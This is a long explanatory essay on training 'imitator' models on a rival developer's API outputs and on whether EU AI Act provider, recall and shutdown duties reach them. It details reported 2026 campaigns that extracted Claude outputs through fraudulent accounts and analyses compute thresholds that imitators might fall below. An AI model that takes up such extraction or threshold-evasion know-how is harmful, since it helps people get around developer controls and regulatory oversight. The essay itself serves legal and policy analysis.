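# Models trained on another developer's outputs: do a frontier developer's regulatory and shutdown duties reach them?

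## How a model is built from another model's outputs, and which duties are at issue

Output distillation means training one artificial intelligence model on the answers of another. Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. Developers routinely distil their own models, usually to get a small, cheap version of a large one. A company can also distil a rival's model without having a copy of it, provided it can collect enough of the model's answers. An *imitator* is a student trained on another developer's outputs by someone who never had access to the teacher's inner workings.

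Laws on advanced AI place duties on the company that builds a model or puts it on the market. In serious cases, those duties can include taking the model off the market or shutting it down. An imitator has a different maker, often in a different country, but it may reproduce some of the abilities that brought the teacher under regulation. The dispute is over whether the imitator's maker, the teacher's developer, or both are responsible for it. A further question is whether an order against the teacher could or should extend to the imitator.

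### Weights, outputs and the training of a student

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a program that uses them. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. Meta and Alibaba publish weights for their Llama and Qwen models, which makes these models "open-weight".

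Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models. Customers reach those models through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets their software send a request and receive text, the model's output, in return. The developer can close a customer's account, replace the model behind the API or switch it off, but it cannot take back outputs it has already delivered.

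To distill a model through an API, the student's maker gathers questions and tasks in the areas where it wants the student to improve, such as programming, sends them to the teacher, and stores each answer with its prompt. Some answers include the reasoning the teacher writes out before its conclusion, which makers value because the student then trains on the method as well as the result. The maker then removes answers that are wrong, garbled or repetitive. For computer code, it can run each program and keep only those that pass a test.

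The student then trains on the remaining pairs by predicting the teacher's answers one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer consisting of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the usual training loss is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the student's weights, and p_θ is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. A token adds about 2.3 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.1, and about 0.22 if the probability is 0.8. The training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss, and after enough answers the student tends to write what the teacher would have written. An older form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens at each step, which carry more information, but a commercial API generally returns only the chosen text.

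The student receives none of the teacher's weights. The two models can differ in size, internal design and how they split text into tokens. Once training ends, the student runs without the teacher.

### Models that start from someone else's weights

Fine-tuning, quantising and merging all require access to an existing model's weights, which distillation does not. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, so the new weights are the old ones plus a change. Quantising rounds each weight to fewer digits, from 16 bits to 4 for example, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Merging combines models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging their weights position by position. Each method produces a weight-based derivative, which an outsider cannot make from a model whose weights have never left its developer's servers. Engineers also use the term "supervised fine-tuning"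 for training a student model on a teacher's answers, but the weights being adjusted are the student's.

A student can be trained on another model's outputs wherever its own starting weights came from. A pure imitator starts from random numbers, or from a model its maker trained, and takes only outputs from anyone else. Many makers instead start from a third party's open weights, which is cheaper, and then train on another model's outputs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave a well-known demonstration of this hybrid technique with its reasoning model R1. According to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026), the team used data generated by R1 to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, and then published the weights. DeepSeek's terms allowed others to distil from R1 too, and each smaller version also listed the licence of its base model.

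DeepSeek was distilling its own model, R1, so it was not imitating a rival. If another company had trained Qwen's weights on R1's answers, its model would have been both a weight-based derivative of Qwen and an imitator of R1. The European Union's rule on downstream modifiers, companies that change someone else's existing model, appears to cover only the model's relationship to Qwen.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

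Most published figures on the distillation of rival models come from the teacher models' developers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The requests concentrated on coding, tool use and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and a developer can use such grades to train a student model by reward instead of by example. Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, the observations of industry partners. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the student model was still in training.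 When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed on 10 September with much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | none reported | over 151 million, May to July |
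| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | none reported | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | none reported | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, though over periods of very different length. They measure traffic, which is only loosely related to how much of a student model comes from its teacher. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu used most of some 3 million exchanges over one ten-day period to clean material it had already extracted. The counts can also be too low, because they can miss purchased transcripts. SenseTime, another company in the September report, trained partly on transcripts of Claude conversations bought from data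 vendors. A company that relied wholly on such purchases could build an imitator without ever being the developer's customer or accepting its terms of use.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and passing off the replies as the work of their own models. 林's report separates this from distillation, because a service that relays questions needs the outside model for every answer, while a distilled model, once trained, produces its own. Anthropic says both companies saved some of the relayed exchanges for training, so the same traffic could be used both to answer customers and to train a model.

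Two days before Anthropic's second report, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar charges against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. For Moonshot alone, they list teachers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the maker of Grok. If the agencies are right, an imitator can have many teachers, and any rule that ties an imitator to its teacher must allow for more than one.

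Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with other evidence. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of its teachers includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They also write that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model. But Anthropic's September report describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models and mentions Fable as a target only in Zhipu's case. These discrepancies don't disprove the general charge, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's lists to establish which models' outputs were used to train any particular model. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank,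 labels the exchange counts allegations by the provider. It adds that the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models does not by itself show how much is due to distillation and how much to Chinese engineering.

Moonshot has given the fullest answer of the accused companies, about K3, the model it released in mid-July 2026. In a press interview on 21 July, Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, attributed K3's gains to original architecture and denied that the model was a distilled copy of existing ones (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). His denial doesn't rule out some use of other models' outputs in training. According to the same article, Dean Ball of OpenAI conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. On 30 September, OpenAI nevertheless accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling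 models*). Ball's concession and OpenAI's accusation are compatible if distillation contributed to K3's performance without explaining all of it.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology the day after Huang's interview. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's public release on 1 July and K3's launch. The gap was longer than Xian suggested, because Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June, but five weeks is still a short time to collect data and train on it. Several outside experts wrote on X that the accusation was reckless and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

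The companies said less about the September charges. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Moonshot also declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's report, according to 林.

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and a double standard, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). It repeated the point after the advisory. According to an article in the state-run Global Times, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used around the world and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

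The two sides agree that distillation itself is ordinary practice. Anthropic and the American agencies object to distillation done without permission and on a large scale. Permission matters a great deal in a breach-of-contract claim between companies but much less to a safety regulator, because a model distilled with permission can be just as dangerous as one distilled without it.

### Provider, withdrawal, recall and shutdown

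The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most developed law on the question. It puts its duties on a model's *provider*, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, like the models behind Claude, GPT and Kimi. Its provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

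Heavier duties apply to a *systemic-risk model*, a general-purpose model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations) meets this definition, and the European Commission can designate others. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

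*Withdrawal* means stopping a product that is still in the supply chain from being made available. *Recall* means that the provider gets back, takes out of service or disables products that users already have. The Act defines both words for AI systems, the finished products built around models, but it lets the Commission request the withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model too. *Shutdown* means ending a model's operation wherever the person under the duty controls it. The Act does not define this term, and its common use comes from American proposals, chiefly California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

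When a model is available only through its developer's API, withdrawal, recall and shutdown have nearly the same effect, because one company holds every running copy. But once the weights are public, withdrawal stops the official download, recall would have to reach copies on other people's computers, and shutdown ends only the copies that the developer itself runs.

Chen and Li, citing the Financial Times, mention that the US administration used export controls in 2026 to curb foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models for a time. Suppose that an American developer sells access in Europe to a systemic-risk model, and that the European Commission orders it to withdraw and recall the model because it gives usable help with attacks on power grids. The developer closes the API that afternoon, which also cuts off a start-up whose chatbot only forwarded questions to the model. A year earlier,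 however, a company in a third country had collected several million of the model's answers, used them to train a student model from open weights, and published the result. An insurer in Lyon runs that student model on its own servers, and it still answers questions after the developer has done everything the order requires.

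## The view that the imitator is a new model and only its maker answers for it

The AI Act has no category for models trained on another model's outputs, and on the simplest reading it doesn't need one. A company that trains a model and releases it in the EU under its own name is that model's provider, whatever training data it used. The original model's developer is the provider only of the original and has no duties for the imitator. An order to withdraw the original therefore leaves the imitator on the market, and a regulator who wants the imitator withdrawn has to direct an order to its maker.

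The Act's wording supports this reading better than any other. The maker's duties are not necessarily heavy, though, and a maker who starts from someone else's open weights may have no provider duties at all.

### Who counts as the provider

Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The teacher's developer did not train the imitator or commission anyone to do so, and it does not offer the imitator to anyone, so it meets neither condition. It contributed only text, and the definition does not cover suppliers of training data; if it did, news publishers would be providers of most language models on sale.

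The student's maker meets both parts of the definition. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. According to Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a company can do this through a software library, an API, a direct download or a physical copy. The maker's location makes no difference, because Article 2(1)(a) covers providers outside the EU. These providers must generally also appoint a representative in the EU.

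The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give some standard cases of who counts as a model's provider. A company is the provider if it uploads its model to a repository run by someone else, or if it has another firm develop a model on its behalf. None of the cases treats a company as the provider of a rival's model because the rival learned from its product. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

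Hacker and Holweg apply the definition to distillation in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025). They argue that distilling a model generally produces a new one, because the student's smaller size and different training can change how reliably it reasons, how often it invents facts and how sensitive it is to its inputs. They think the case is even stronger when different companies develop the student and the teacher. For example, they write that if DeepSeek did distil some of its models from OpenAI's, those models "clearly do constitute new models", however closely their behaviour matches that of OpenAI's models. They also consider a model new if a company trains it from scratch but copies every architectural choice of a competitor.

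A practical argument also supports this allocation. Only the student's maker has the information and access needed to document the student's training, test the student for dangerous behaviour or protect its weights. The teacher's developer may not know the student exists.

An exception in the guidelines can move responsibility from the maker to a company that uses the student, but not to the teacher's developer. Suppose the maker supplies the student only outside the EU and clearly and unequivocally rules out its use in the EU. If a European company then builds the student into a system and puts that system into service in the EU, the European Commission would treat that company as the model's provider. The insurer in Lyon could therefore be the provider of the model on its own servers if the licence contained such a clause.

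The guidelines concern only the AI Act, so provider status does not settle who pays for damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable when a defect causes death, injury, damage to consumers' property or loss of their data. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company should also be a manufacturer under the directive if it becomes a new provider under the Act by substantially modifying a model. The maker of a new model is a manufacturer in the ordinary sense, so the maker of an imitator would answer for both compliance and these kinds of damage.

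### The rule for companies that change an existing model

An opponent can reply that a student model trained to produce the outputs its teacher model would have produced is only an altered version of the teacher. This matters because the Commission has a separate and more lenient rule for altered models.

The Act deals with modified models only in its recitals. Recital 97 says that general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models". Recital 109 says that the provider's duties in such a case should be limited to the modification. The provider might, for example, add information about the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation. Neither recital specifies when the company making the change becomes a provider.

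Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only when its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modifier uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

Some modifiers cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, so the Commission sets a fixed threshold for them. It is one third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and one third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise. The Commission chose 10^23 because it generally regards a model trained with more compute than that as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

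A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and summarise only its own training data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model is one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk.

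The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than one third of the original model's compute. The FAQ treats this criterion as the whole test, although the guidelines present it as only indicative.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had first proposed a stricter rule. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the office would have presumed that anyone who modified a model was a provider once the modification used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, however large the original model was.

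The rule appears unchanged since the Commission approved the text in July 2025 and formally adopted it that November. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, lists postponed deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on "nudifier" apps and several other changes, none of which concerns companies that modify general-purpose models. The European Commission's web page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025, and the criteria that Mayer Brown summarises match the 2025 text, although the firm gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, which could suggest a revision.

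The AI Office has since published a longer FAQ. According to CADE's news summary, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the FAQ explains that obligations may shift with the level of modification and with "operational control" over the resulting system. If control matters, that also favours making the imitator's maker responsible, because the teacher's developer has no control over the imitator.

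### Why training on outputs is not modification

The one-third test makes sense only if someone is changing an existing set of weights. For large language models of the usual dense transformer design, the European Commission approximates training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves P as it was, so P cancels out of the comparison:

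C_modification ÷ C_original ≈ D_new ÷ D_original

Crossing the threshold means training the model on more than a third as much data as it was originally trained on. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed threshold would have treated those who modify large models and those who modify small ones unequally.

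With an imitator, the parameter counts belong to two different models and do not cancel:

C_student ÷ C_teacher ≈ (P_student ÷ P_teacher) × (D_student ÷ D_teacher)

A student with a tenth of the teacher's parameters, trained on as much data as the teacher, has a ratio of 0.1, well below one third, even though its maker trained every weight. The ratio is low because the student is small, and it does not measure how much the student differs from its teacher.

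A footnote in the guidelines also supports the new-model view, but only indirectly. In it, the Commission considers whether the original provider or a downstream company is the one modifying a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's API. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The support is indirect because the footnote concerns cases where one of two companies has changed the model's weights, while output distillation leaves the teacher's weights unchanged.

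The rest of the modifier rule also fits imitation poorly. A modifier is supposed to add to the original model's documentation, which the maker of an imitator normally doesn't have. The rule is also written for a single original model. US security agencies have accused Moonshot of using models from four American developers as teachers, and the guidelines provide no way to decide which model's training compute the one-third threshold should be based on.

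The duty to cooperate is another difficulty. Hacker and Holweg hold that the duties to cooperate along the supply chain in Article 25(2) do not arise when a company creates an entirely new model, but they extend parts of Article 25 to modified models by analogy. If imitation counted as modification and the duty to cooperate came with it, Anthropic might have to help the companies it accuses of fraud to document their models.

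*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) also offers some support for this view. It reviews how academic papers, regulators and standards bodies use the two terms, and proposes that an AI model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture. An imitator has different parameters from its teacher and often a different architecture, so it is a separate model under that definition. The proposal has no legal force, but a court that adopted it would not need to compare the two models' behaviour.

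Some practitioners describe distillation as modification. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the ways of modifying a model and cites Hacker and Holweg for the claim that it can be a substantial modification. The journal version of Hacker and Holweg's article, which appeared about a month later, puts distillation at the top of a scale of customisation techniques, but its legal analysis discusses it under the creation of entirely new models. Whether distillation counts as substantial modification or as creating a new model makes little difference in Hacker and Holweg's scheme, where substantial modifiers also become providers, but it makes a large difference under the Commission's compute test.

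The similarity of student and teacher is a more serious objection. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. It proposes measuring how much the altered model's range of abilities, or its answers to individual questions, differ from the original's. On either measure, a student that closely imitates its teacher could score as almost the same model.

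But their method starts from a model that is known to have been altered and measures how much it has changed. It does not test whether one model descends from another. Two companies that train on much the same public text can produce models that give similar answers, even if neither copied the other. If similar answers were enough to make two models legally the same, independently built models could be treated as having the same provider.

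### When a developer distils its own model

The European Commission does treat distillation as continuing an existing model when it is done by or for that model's provider. Developers often produce several versions of a model by distilling, quantising or merging it, and the Commission found it hard to say where one model stops and the next begins. It therefore adopted a broad rule that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, and that any later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, belongs to the same model.

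If a frontier developer distils its largest model into a small version for phones, the small version therefore counts as the same model under the Act. The developer must keep the documentation up to date to cover it. If the large model poses systemic risk, the developer must also keep assessing and reducing that risk for the small one. Hacker and Holweg would treat the small version as a new model, since they think distillation generally produces one, even within a single company.

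The Commission's rule is hard to apply in some cases. If the developer gives the small model a large pre-training run of its own, using the big model's answers as part of the data, the small model could be either a later stage of the big one, because the Commission's guidelines name distillation as an example of how a provider develops a model, or a new model, because it has its own pre-training run. DeepSeek's small versions of R1 are difficult for a different reason. They look like part of R1's lifecycle because DeepSeek distilled them from its own model, but it built them on the weights of Qwen and Llama, which also makes DeepSeek a modifier of those models.

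Opponents of the new-model view can cite the lifecycle rule, under which two sets of weights may count as one model in law. But the rule covers only work done by the provider or on its behalf, and the Commission adds that different considerations apply when another actor modifies the model. A company that distils a rival's model without permission is not acting on the rival's behalf, and a company that distils it under an ordinary licence usually isn't either.

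### One student, classified three ways

This example shows why the choice of label matters. A company trains a student model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, some of which are answers from a rival's model, the teacher. Under the Commission's formula, training the student takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher is a systemic-risk model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 80 times as much.

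| Status of the student | Threshold for provider status | Result for its maker |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 10^23 FLOP | Provider of a general-purpose model, with duties covering the whole model |
| Modification of the teacher, whose compute is known | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | Not a provider on the compute test |
| Modification of the teacher, whose compute the maker can neither know nor estimate | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Provider of a presumed systemic-risk model |

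If the student counts as a new model, its training compute is far above the level for general-purpose models but below the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk, at least if only the student's own training counts. The Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk. If the student counts as a modification of its teacher, its maker escapes a provider's duties, because the student used 1.3 per cent of the teacher's compute. The fixed fallback figure gives the opposite result, because the student's compute is almost twice that figure.

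In this example, calling imitation "modification" removes all of the maker's duties unless the maker does not know the teacher's compute, even though the label seems to tighten the rules by tying imitators to the powerful models they learned from. The teacher's developer could free its imitators from provider status by publishing that figure. A credible outside estimate might have the same effect, since the fallback applies only if the maker cannot estimate the figure either.

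The problem gets worse with larger students. If a maker used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a student, the Act would presume that the student poses systemic risk if it counted as a new model. As a modification of the same teacher, the student would have used only 4 per cent of the teacher's compute, and its maker would again escape the duties.

The compute threshold is arguably only indicative, and the real test is whether the model has changed significantly. That test suits imitators even less than the threshold does. The more faithfully a student model reproduces its teacher, the smaller the change and the weaker the case for making the student's maker a provider. A company that copied a dangerous ability perfectly would therefore be less likely to count as a provider than one that copied it badly.

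It is also unclear which compute would count as the modification. The figure of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP covers the student's whole training run, most of which may have nothing to do with the teacher. Suppose the maker collected 150 million answers, roughly the number of exchanges in the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, at 2,000 tokens each. Those 0.3 trillion tokens would be 2 per cent of the training data. Training on them once would take about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the fallback figure too. If only this part counted, the maker would escape whether or not it knew the teacher's compute.

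Treating the student as a new model avoids these puzzles, but its maker's duties can be light. According to the European Commission, if the maker publishes the student under a free and open-source licence, the Act exempts the maker from keeping technical documentation, informing companies that build on the model and appointing an EU representative. The maker must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

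To qualify for the exemption, the maker must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, and may not charge for the model. A licence that bars commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users does not qualify. Systemic-risk models are not exempt. Under this view, the maker of a small student model with open weights is clearly responsible for it, but whether the maker has any safety duties depends on whether the model poses systemic risk.

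The student's compliance deadline also depends on its own release date. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that released an imitator in 2026 cannot claim the extra time because its teacher is older.

### Who answers for changes below the threshold

If a modifier stays below the threshold and does not become a provider, someone else might have to answer for the modified model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who that is. The firm infers that responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, even if it did not make the change. If imitation counts as modification, this would make the teacher's developer responsible for the 70-billion-parameter student.

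The guidelines offer Orrick some support. The Commission justifies the threshold by saying that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications, which suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones and allow for them in its own risk assessment. But considering in advance what customers might do to a model is a much narrower task than taking over the duties for every model they produce. The lifecycle rule also counts against Orrick's view, because the Commission limits it to development by the provider or on its behalf, which excludes a stranger's fine-tuning.

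Even if Orrick is right about fine-tuning, its reasoning does not apply to imitators. The firm makes an exception for a modified model that a licensee places on the market under its own name or trademark, and companies usually release imitators that way. It also advises the original provider to use the licence to require reports on modifications, audit rights and compensation for fines. A company that trained on purchased transcripts has no licence from the teacher's developer, and one that opened thousands of fraudulent accounts is unlikely to comply with reporting terms.

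Lawyers disagree about whether rebranding alone makes a company a model's provider. Hacker and Holweg would also treat a company as the provider of a general-purpose model if it put its own name on someone else's. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold chatbots based on GPT-4 under a new name. The company concluded that it was not the model's provider because it had barely altered the model. The dispute makes little difference for an imitator, because its maker both trained and named the model and so meets Article 3(3) without the branding argument.

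### Students built on open weights

The modifier rule applies to a company that takes a third party's open-weight model and trains it on a rival model's answers. The company is modifying the open-weight model, so the threshold depends on the compute used to train that model, not the rival's.

Suppose the base also has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. One third of that training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. To exceed that, the modifier would have to train the base on more than 5 trillion further tokens. The 150 million answers in the earlier example come to 0.3 trillion tokens, so the modifier would have to train on all of them about seventeen times.

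The least satisfactory result of the new-model view is that a company that trains its student from scratch is a provider, while one that reaches similar abilities more cheaply, by training someone else's weights on the same answers, may not be. The AI Office first proposed a stricter threshold of 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which would have covered the second company, since a single pass through the answers uses about 40 times that much. The fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for ordinary models would cover it too, but that applies only if the modifier cannot estimate the base model's compute, and developers of open-weight models often publish the parameter and token counts needed to do so.

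A modifier could still become a provider. The threshold is indicative, so the Commission could find that the teacher's answers had significantly changed the base's capabilities, although the wording of its own FAQ would make that harder to argue. Some modifiers will also use far more compute than the example allows. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that all the training after the initial run may have accounted for 40 per cent of the total compute for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. That is two thirds of what the initial run used, so a company that trained an open base with reinforcement learning on a similar scale could cross the threshold.

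Hacker and Holweg would also change the test, keeping the compute threshold but adding "consequence scanning", a structured check for serious risks that the modification might create or increase. They point to experiments in which fine-tuning on a small amount of data changed a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly, which a compute threshold cannot detect. If the check found major risks, the modifier would become a provider however little compute it had used. A company that trained an open base model on a frontier model's answers about breaking into computer networks would probably fail such a check. Endal and colleagues also criticise the threshold for missing important changes that take little compute. The drawback of the wider test is that many small companies would have to assess modifications that turn out to be harmless.

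None of these routes depends on the teacher's legal status. If the base is not a systemic-risk model, a modifier who crosses the one-third threshold becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, even if the answers came from the most capable model on the market. The Commission would then have to show that the student poses systemic risk based on the student's own compute or capabilities.

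The insurer in Lyon is running a model of this kind. Its provider could be the company in the third country that trained it or, if that company has ruled out use in the EU, the insurer itself. On Orrick's reading, the developer of the open-weight base might also bear some responsibility. None of these rules would make the American developer whose model supplied the answers responsible for the insurer's model.

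## The view that capability should decide, and what the compute thresholds catch

A regulator could also consider only what a model can do, regardless of how it was made. On this view, a student model that gives usable help with attacks on power grids needs the same safeguards as any other model that can, whether its maker got the ability from a rival's answers, its own research or both. The student's maker is still its provider, but how strict the maker's duties are would depend on the student's abilities, however small its training run.

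The main advantage of judging a model by its capability is that the regulator has much less to prove. It can test the student directly, without having to find out which models supplied the training data, choose between several teachers or decide whether any developer gave permission. None of those facts makes the student more or less dangerous. The AI Act's preamble also supports this view. According to Recital 111, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

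Supporters add that training compute, the Act's main measure of capability, is a poor proxy for it. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models with a commercial interest in the rules, argued in its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* that compute is not the same as capability or risk. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that sorting models by a single number departs from the technologically neutral approach on which lawmakers first based the Act.

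Distillation makes training compute a worse proxy for capability, because a developer can improve a model with data instead of more compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Language models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80 per cent of them. Researchers later fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote, and raised its score from 45 to 68 per cent with about 2 per cent of its original training compute. Small models still seemed less flexible across subjects than large ones, so the example shows only that a developer can add a particular skill with little compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) supports compute thresholds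 but includes distillation among the loopholes that should be closed.

### What the AI Act already allows

The Act already defines a systemic-risk model by its capability. Under Article 51, the model must have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, but its provider can try to rebut that presumption, and a model below that figure can still meet the definition.

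According to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider must comply as soon as its model meets the definition. But providers currently have to notify the Commission only when their model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or when their changes to someone else's systemic-risk model reach the compute threshold for modifications. The maker of a student model below the threshold therefore need not tell anyone. High test scores won't trigger notification unless the Commission adds benchmarks through a delegated act, which lets it amend details of an EU law.

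The Commission can also designate a model without a notification, under Article 51(1)(b), if it finds that the model matches the most advanced ones in either capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. The provider takes on the heavier duties when the Commission informs it of the decision, and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

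The word "impact" gives the Commission some extra discretion. Recital 111 mentions models that affect the EU market through their reach, and *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure reach. Some risks, such as those from biased answers, become systemic when very many people use the same model. A model trained cheaply on another's outputs might therefore qualify as a systemic risk if it had enough users, even if it were noticeably less capable than its teacher.

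Only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model, and compute is just a guide to whether a model is general-purpose, too. The Commission's indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP, but under its guidelines a model below the threshold is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Training a student with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would use 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The student could still be a general-purpose model if its teacher's answers had made it competent at a wide range of tasks.

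Specialised models are harder to bring under the Act. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3, a family of protein-design models trained with at most about 10^24 FLOP, could ease several steps in making a biological weapon. They note that Annex XIII expressly mentions biological sequences, but conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present because the guidelines tie generality to human language.

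A model trained to imitate Claude or GPT writes ordinary text, so it counts as general-purpose. But if a developer distilled only a teacher model's skill at breaking into computer networks, and the resulting model could do little else, it might not count as general-purpose. The Commission could not then designate it, however good it was at breaking into networks.

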